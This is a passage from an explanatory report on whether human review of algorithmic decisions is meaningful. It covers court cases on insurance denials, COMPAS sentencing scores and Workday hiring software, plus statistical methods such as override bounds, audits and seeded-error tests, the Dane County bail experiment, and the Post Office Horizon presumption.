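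UnitedHealth has invoked the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the defence came too late, and cited an earlier Minnesota case in which it failed because the defendant there had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September 2026, moved one deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest.

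In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them represent other patients, and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its amended answer on 4 September, and the timetable may have changed since then.

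### Risk scores in Wisconsin sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's risk scores. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

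Loomis argued that this violated due process in three ways. The company kept its method secret, so he could not check the scores' accuracy. The scores described groups of people, while he was entitled to a sentence based on his own circumstances. And the tool took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see how the tool weighted them. The Houston judge later recognised a much stronger right to check for teachers. The court also accepted that including gender made the scores more accurate. On the second argument, it held that a judge may consider a score along with other information as long as the score does not determine the outcome. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may consider them when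 judging whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

To support these limits, the court required every sentencing report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how the tool weights its factors, on the ground that this is proprietary.
- The scores identify groups at high risk and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
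- Nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The tool's designers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

A sentencing judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The trial judge in Loomis's case said after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

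Whether a score was determinative is harder to establish than the ruling suggests. In the ordinary sense, a factor is determinative if the outcome would have been different without it. In a close case, any factor that carries weight can change the outcome. If a score is never allowed to do so, it cannot affect anyone's sentence, and there is little reason to show it to the judge. The court seems to have meant only that the score must not be the sole basis for the sentence. But the law usually allows a wide range of sentences for a crime. If the seriousness of an offence could justify either three years or six, a judge can truthfully cite it in support of six even if the score persuaded her to choose six over three.

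Warnings can do some good. A judge who knows that nobody has validated a tool locally may trust it less, and a defence lawyer can cite the warning in court. However, the judge cannot work out from the warnings how far to correct a score. If she reads that the tool may overrate the risk posed by minority offenders, she still doesn't know whether the high score in front of her should have been medium. She may also stop reading the warnings eventually, because the same text appears in every report.

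The experimental evidence is not encouraging either. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals who received such a warning followed a discriminatory system as readily as others followed a fair one. Unlike recruiters, judges have to give public reasons, but the warnings would not reveal whether the score had swayed a judge without her noticing.

A court could check whether a risk score influenced a sentence by having the judge record a provisional sentence before seeing the score. *Loomis* does not require this, so a defendant usually has only the judge's account of what influenced her.

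### A vendor's part in job rejections

The patients in *Lokken* rely on a promise of human review, but a job applicant usually has no such promise and no contract with the company that screens her application. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, concerns whether she can sue that company for discrimination.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's recruitment software, and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplies tools and that its customers control their own hiring.

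On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated part of the screening to its software. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a rule the employer wrote would not make its maker an agent, but Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which made it plausible that no person had read the application.

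The remaining claim was for disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, regardless of intent. Human review is no defence to such a claim if the disadvantage survives it. Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 40 apply for jobs, and the software recommends 300 of the younger group and 180 of the older one. Hiring managers read only the recommended applications, assess them carefully and interview a third of each group, or 100 younger people and 60 older ones. The managers have treated everyone they read about equally, but older applicants still get interviews at 60% of the rate of younger ones, the same ratio as in the software's recommendations.

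On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. Workday had objected that the applicants, employers and jobs were too different to consider together, but Lin thought the applicants shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. The group could be enormous, since Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings do not decide whether any of the tools discriminates, and a judge can break up a preliminary collective after the parties gather more evidence.

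One employer may use the software on only a few hundred applicants, too few to reveal a moderate gap between age groups. But Workday handles applications for thousands of employers, so its records could reveal a pattern even if every manager believes she made her own decisions.

### What the written rules require of a person

Several American rules now describe what a person must do when software contributes to a decision. They differ in whether a person's involvement releases the organisation from its duties, is itself a duty, or makes no difference.

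| Rule | In force | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | 1 January 2026, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and usually a way to opt out, unless a person who can interpret the output analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision |
| California civil rights regulations on employment | 1 October 2025 | No unlawful discrimination through software that makes a decision or helps a person to make one |
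| California's law on health insurers (SB 1120) | 1 January 2025 | A licensed doctor or other competent professional must decide whether care is medically necessary |
| Texas's law on health insurers (SB 815) | 1 September 2025 | The reviewer may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona's law on health insurers (HB 2175) | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each denial for medical necessity individually and use independent judgement |
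| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | Strengthened for coverage from 1 January 2024 | The insurer must consider the patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and a suitable professional must review a denial before it goes out |

California's privacy regulations come closest to Article 22. They apply to larger businesses that use software for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. As in Europe, a business can avoid duties by having a person take part, so the regulators had to define how much participation is enough. A hiring manager who glances at low-rated candidates and rejects them would probably not meet the definition, because she has not analysed anything. The definition is less detailed than the British regulator's draft on when the review must happen, and it does not cover the reviewer's workload. A business also need not offer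 an opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision, but this helps only those who appeal.

Under California's employment regulations, by contrast, an employer gains nothing by adding a reviewer unless she prevents the discrimination. The regulations cover software even if it only assists a person. They also require employers to keep related records for four years, which would help an applicant in Mobley's position.

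The state laws on health insurers require human review. Texas has the strictest wording, because "partly" could cover a system that prepares a denial for a doctor to sign. It is less clear whether the word would cover software that only suggests when to review a patient, which an insurer could call scheduling. Arizona requires independent judgement, which is central to meaningful oversight but hard for an inspector to check. California forbids insurers to use a tool that relies solely on group data, a weakness that Wisconsin's judges are warned about, and allows regulators to inspect the tools.

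These state laws probably do not help patients like Lokken, because Tunheim's reasoning on federal law would apply to any state rule about how a Medicare Advantage insurer decides on coverage. Federal law also exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance rules.

Medicare Advantage patients therefore depend mainly on the federal rules, which address almost exactly the practice alleged in *Lokken*. In guidance from February 2024, the Medicare agency said that an insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. Many of the denials in the lawsuit came before the 2024 changes. A patient who thinks her insurer has ignored the rules can appeal her own denial, but the reviewers decide only whether she needs care. The agency is responsible for investigating how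 the insurer treats other patients.

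## What evidence would show that oversight is real

A court or regulator can often check whether an organisation's reviewers actually review cases, because most case-handling software records which files people open, how long they take and what they change. The discovery order in *Lokken* covered several kinds of evidence about reviewers, and the ICO wants organisations to record how a person took part in each decision.

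### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | That nobody opened the file before the decision | Whether someone who opened it read it |
| Time per case | That the reviewer was too quick to have read the file | Whether she used a longer time well |
| Override logs with reasons | That reviewers changed outcomes, and their stated grounds | Whether those changes were right, and whether the unchanged outputs were |
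| Targets and appraisals | That managers rewarded speed or agreement | Whether a particular reviewer gave in to the pressure |
| Training material | What the organisation told reviewers to do | What they actually did |
| Audits | How many decisions in a sample were wrong | Whether reviewers caught or caused errors, unless the auditor also has the system's original output |
| Appeals | That particular decisions were wrong | How many of the others were |

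Access logs are most useful for proving that no review took place. If nobody opened a file before the agency refused a claim, nobody considered the evidence in it, even if the decision letter has an employee's name on it. An entry in the log proves much less, since a reviewer can open a file and approve the output without reading the evidence. A court should ask for the logs of every system the reviewer used, because she may have looked up evidence such as payslips in a separate database.

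An average of four minutes per case could mean that a reviewer spent ten seconds on half the files and nearly eight minutes on the rest, so the court needs the time for each case. Even then, if a reviewer leaves a file open during an hour-long lunch, that hour will look like time spent studying it.

Written reasons favour judgements that are easy to put into words. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may begin to doubt her impression because it is harder to explain than a number. If she accepts the score, the override log will not show that she had doubts about the applicant.

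The records are more convincing together. Suppose a benefits agency's manual requires caseworkers to check every claimant's payslips, but the access logs show they opened the payslips in 4% of cases. The review would look thorough to someone who read only the manual.

### How the override rate limits the catch rate

The override rate and the system's error rate are sometimes enough for a court to show, without examining any individual case, that human review achieves very little.

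Suppose reviewers see N outputs. Write e for the share that are wrong and o for the share that reviewers override. There are then eN wrong outputs and oN overrides. Reviewers have to override an output to correct it, so they cannot have corrected more than oN errors. Dividing by the number of errors gives:

catch rate ≤ oN / eN = o / e

The invented benefits agency's lenient threshold produces 11,400 flags, of which 9,800 (86%) are wrong. If reviewers override 5% of the flags, they change 570 outcomes. Even if every override is correct, they catch only about 6% of the 9,800 errors, and at least 9,230 people with sound claims are still worse off because of a false flag. The agency cannot rebut this by showing that its overrides are accurate, because this is the result when all of them are.

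The bound is much less informative when the system is usually right. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers override 200. The catch rate could be as high as 100%, because the reviewers may have overridden exactly the wrong outputs. But the override rate would also be 2% if they had changed 200 correct outputs and missed every error, leaving 400 wrong decisions where the system alone would have made 200.

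For this reason, nobody can interpret an override rate without an estimate of the tool's error rate. Spanish police, for example, agreed with 95% of VioGén's risk scores. This may reflect trust in the tool, as the EDPS's TechDispatch acknowledges, or a lack of independent judgement. The officers could have corrected every wrong score if 5% of the scores were wrong, but at most a fifth of the wrong scores if 25% were.

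### Random audits

An audit can supply the missing error rate. The agency draws a random sample of cases that reviewers have finished, and an experienced assessor decides each one again from the evidence, without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. The agency then compares the assessor's decision with both.

Suppose the auditor examines 400 flagged claims and finds that 344 of the flags were wrong and 56 were right. Reviewers had overridden 20 flags, 17 of them wrong and three right, so they corrected 4.9% of the wrong flags and reversed 5.4% of the right ones. Most of their overrides were correct, but they would have done about as well by choosing 20 files at random, because most of the flags were wrong.

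TechDispatch points out two limits of checking a sample. The auditor reviews decisions that have already taken effect and may already have caused harm, and wrong decisions outside the sample are not corrected. TechDispatch recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An agency that follows this advice has to adjust for the extra checks when it calculates an overall error rate, or the system will look worse than it is.

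The auditor can also be wrong. If she relies on the same out-of-date income record as the system and the reviewer, all three will reach the same wrong answer. Contacting some of the claimants would reveal such errors.

Two people can also review the same cases without knowing each other's decisions, which TechDispatch describes as a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". Their results give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 20, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's errors. If she also found a third of all the errors, there were 60 in total. Together the reviewers found 40, so they missed about 20. This assumes that they work independently and that all errors are equally hard to spot. If some errors are hard for everyone, they probably missed more.

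### Planting known errors

Random audits work poorly when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 contains about eight errors, too few to show whether reviewers catch a quarter of them or half. An organisation can instead run a seeded error test, in which it mixes deliberately wrong outputs with the real ones and counts how many of the planted errors reviewers catch.

Airport security uses a technique called threat image projection, in which software adds realistic but fictional threats, such as weapons, to the X-ray images that screeners check. The threats appear at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted or missed each one. TechDispatch recommends the technique mainly because it keeps people alert and gives them feedback, but the results also measure how well they perform.

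A benefits office could test its reviewers with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It would change the names and dates, attach a wrong recommendation to each claim, and send the claims to reviewers in the normal queue, then stop the resulting decisions before any payment or letter went out. It should also include some disguised claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

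Suppose the office plants 60 errors over a year and reviewers catch nine, or 15%. With so few cases, luck affects the result, so the office should also calculate a range of plausible catch rates. One standard method is the Wilson interval, in which p is the observed share, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 60, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 8% to 26%. If the office repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

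The result is enough to refute a claim that reviewers catch most errors of the kind planted. If they caught half, the chance of catching nine or fewer out of 60 would be less than one in ten million. But the test is too small to show whether the true rate is 10% or 25%, so the office could not prove a modest improvement with a second test of the same size. With 240 planted errors and the same 15% result, the interval would narrow to about 11% to 20%. The average also doesn't show how individual reviewers performed, since one of them may have caught eight of the nine.

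Reviewing 60 planted claims at 16 minutes each takes 16 hours, about 0.5% of the combined 3,000 hours that the hypothetical agency's two reviewers work each year.

The harder problem is making the planted errors realistic. The override rate can help check this. If the agency's reviewers override only 5% of real flags, they catch at most 6% of real errors, but the test's interval for their catch rate starts at 8%. They would therefore have done better on the planted errors than on real ones, perhaps because the planted errors were too obvious or because somebody warned the reviewers about the test.

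Planting errors can also change how well reviewers catch them, because reviewers look harder when they find errors more often and know that some files are tests. A catch rate from a permanent programme describes reviewers working under that programme. An agency that stops testing after a month cannot assume that its reviewers will stay as alert.

### The Dane County experiment

Audits and planted errors depend on somebody knowing the right answer, but a randomised experiment can show how much software influences people's decisions even when nobody knows it.

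In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs this decision. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that the PSA uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history. It produces one six-point score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

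A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, so the allocation was essentially random. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that this allocation continued for 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

The first analysis found that seeing the PSA had little overall effect on decisions or defendants' later behavior. The results hinted that it led to more lenient treatment of women and stricter treatment of men rated as risky, with no clear effect on racial differences.

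A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), tested whether the recommendations made decisions more accurate. It counted two kinds of decisions as mistakes: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. The records show only the first kind, because nobody knows how a person required to post cash bail would have behaved without it.

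Random allocation solves this problem by making the two groups similar. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many would have behaved well on a signature bond, but the number should be about the same in both groups. If 620 defendants in the PSA group got a signature bond and behaved well, compared with 600 in the other group, then the judge must have required needless cash bail from about 20 fewer people when the PSA was available.

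The study found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions from the algorithm's recommendations. Following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. In the large American city, by contrast, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies used different algorithms and methods, and the original Dane County analysis covered only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The bail decision also does not fully determine who goes free, since some people can pay.

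The trial also shows why agreement is weak evidence of deference. In 54.1% of the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge chose a signature bond and the algorithm would have recommended one too. Someone who knew only how often the two agreed might have wrongly concluded that the judge was following the algorithm.

A benefits agency could run a similar experiment by hiding the flag from reviewers in a random half of flagged claims. If reviewers refused 80% of claims when they saw the flag and 30% when they did not, the flag would be changing the outcome for about half of the claimants. If they refused 80% in both groups, the flag would have no overall effect, though reviewers might still be making the same mistakes as the system. The results would be strong evidence for a court deciding whether a score plays a "determining role", the CJEU's phrase in the SCHUFA case.

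The experiment could still understate the system's influence. Reviewers who see flags in half their cases may learn which kinds of cases the system flags and apply the same pattern to the other half. Richer records would help researchers interpret such results. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial of the PSA in Utah, in which researchers have all the information available to judges when they decided. The researchers use it to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone.

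### Why appeal results mislead

When few people appeal, as in *Lokken*, the share of appeals that succeed is weak evidence about the other decisions, although organisations and their critics both often quote it. If a share *a* of people appeal, a share *r* of those win and the appeal body is always right, the share of all decisions that were wrong lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The upper limit applies if every decision nobody appealed was wrong. If 5% of people appeal and 80% of them win, the range is 4% to 99%.

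Differences in who appeals can even make the worse of two agencies look better. Suppose each refuses 10,000 claims:

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 (10%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 200 (20%) | 100 (2%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 90 (1%) | 200 (4%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 69% | 33% |

The second agency makes five times as many mistakes as the first, but the percentage of appeals it loses is less than half as high. This could happen if its letters were so vague that people could not tell what had gone wrong. An agency can therefore improve its appeal figures by making it harder for people with good cases to appeal.

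A random audit that includes refusals nobody appealed can reveal errors that appeal records miss. The reasons appeals succeed can also be more informative than the number that succeed, as with the tribunal rulings against Robodebt.

### Horizon and the burden of proof

If the records are missing or ambiguous, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. English criminal law shows the risk of placing that burden on the person who cannot inspect the system.

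Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on dropping the rule. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, called the requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

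Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The legal commentator David Allen Green quotes the classic version of the rule, which refers to "mechanical instruments", in *Computer says guilty* (2023). The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it was working.

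The repeal coincided with the introduction of Horizon, an accounting system for post office branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches for theft, fraud and false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015. Before Horizon, the average had been about six convictions a year. A High Court case brought by a group of subpostmasters, which ended in December 2019, established that computer errors had caused the shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

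The presumption meant that the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault had to find evidence of it in a system that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Being allowed to rebut the presumption is of little use to a defendant who cannot get the records. The presumption did not create the false shortfalls, and the rise in convictions does not measure its effect, because the rule and the faulty software arrived at about the same time.

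### The state of reform

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. It promised to publish a summary of the responses, but none had appeared with the call for evidence as of September 2026.

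Baroness Chakrabarti then moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in March 2026 that would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Such evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. It also records that Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, was willing to accept this but said it "leaves in place the absurdity" of the presumption.

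Progress on the rules has been slow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) includes an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June, leave the part on hearsay unchanged. Procedural rules may be unable to remove the presumption anyway, because it comes from the common law. The committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), record that members agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, for much the same reason. Changes to criminal procedure would also not help someone who challenges a benefit decision in a tribunal.

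The main argument against reform is that almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so requiring proof that each system works could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence used so widely should not remain above the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function.

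Academics from the Probable Futures project propose a compromise in which prosecutors would carry the burden of proof, but the amount of scrutiny would depend on the technology. Complex probabilistic systems would receive the most scrutiny, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules the least. In the United States, a proposed federal rule would subject machine-generated evidence to much the same tests as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) did not recommend the rule in May and will study it further.

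### Who should prove that a review was real

A similar presumption can protect reviewers. When an employee has signed a decision, people naturally assume that she considered the case, and the person affected has to prove that she did not. Courts put the burden of proof on Uber in Amsterdam but on the patients in the Cigna case.

There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the organisation. It holds the logs and can easily create evidence in advance, for example by planting test errors in its own system, which a claimant cannot do. The organisation would not have to defend each of 100,000 decisions in detail, because one audit or seeded error test can serve as evidence in every case from the same period, together with the log for the particular decision.

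A court could still ask the claimant to show something first, for example that software scored her and that the decision matched its recommendation. The organisation would then have to produce its logs and test results. If it had none, the court would treat the review as merely formal. Disclosure has to come early, because the right to rebut the presumption was not enough for the subpostmasters. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system, and anyone who doubts that a person reviewed her claim faces the same problem.

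A reviewer can consider a case and still decide it wrongly, so a claimant should be able to challenge the outcome as wrong even if the evidence shows that the reviewer considered the case.

### Staged overrides, accurate systems and fair hearings

An organisation that expects regulators to look at its override rate can easily raise it. Managers might tell reviewers to change at least 5% of outputs. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, at least three in every five of those overrides will turn a right answer into a wrong one. Reviewers could also make changes that affect nobody, such as moving a claim from red to amber when both colours lead to the same investigation. Regulators should therefore count only overrides that changed what happened to a person, and check a sample of them. Tests that plant errors in reviewers' files are harder to game because reviewers don't know which files are tests,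 but managers could choose obvious errors or warn their staff. An outside auditor should therefore choose and plant the errors.

Organisations with very accurate systems make the opposite complaint, that their reviewers should change very little. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, one override in 1,000 may be exactly right, and the bound on the catch rate allows for this. But the organisation has to measure its error rate with an audit that doesn't rely on its own reviewers, since reviewers who approve everything make any system look accurate. It can also test the reviewers with planted errors. If they catch 15% and the system makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions a year, they help about 15 people a year, provided they don't overturn any correct decisions. The organisation can then judge whether that result is worth the reviewers' time.

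None of these measures captures the value of a fair hearing, which a claimant can receive even if the outcome stays the same. Reviewers who never override the algorithm may still have listened to claimants.

To judge whether an applicant had a hearing, a court can check whether the agency told her about the problem before deciding, whether anyone spoke to her, and whether the written reasons address what she said. If she explained that a payment was a student loan and the refusal never mentions the loan, she probably did not get a hearing. A sample of letters would show whether the agency sent the same paragraph to hundreds of people who had given different explanations.

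Outcomes still matter as a check. If 2,000 people gave their side of the story and none of them changed a reviewer's mind, a court should ask whether the reviewers had the authority to change anything. As a further test, the agency could plant a fictional case in which the claimant's written explanation, if true, plainly entitles her to the money, and see whether any reviewer follows it up.
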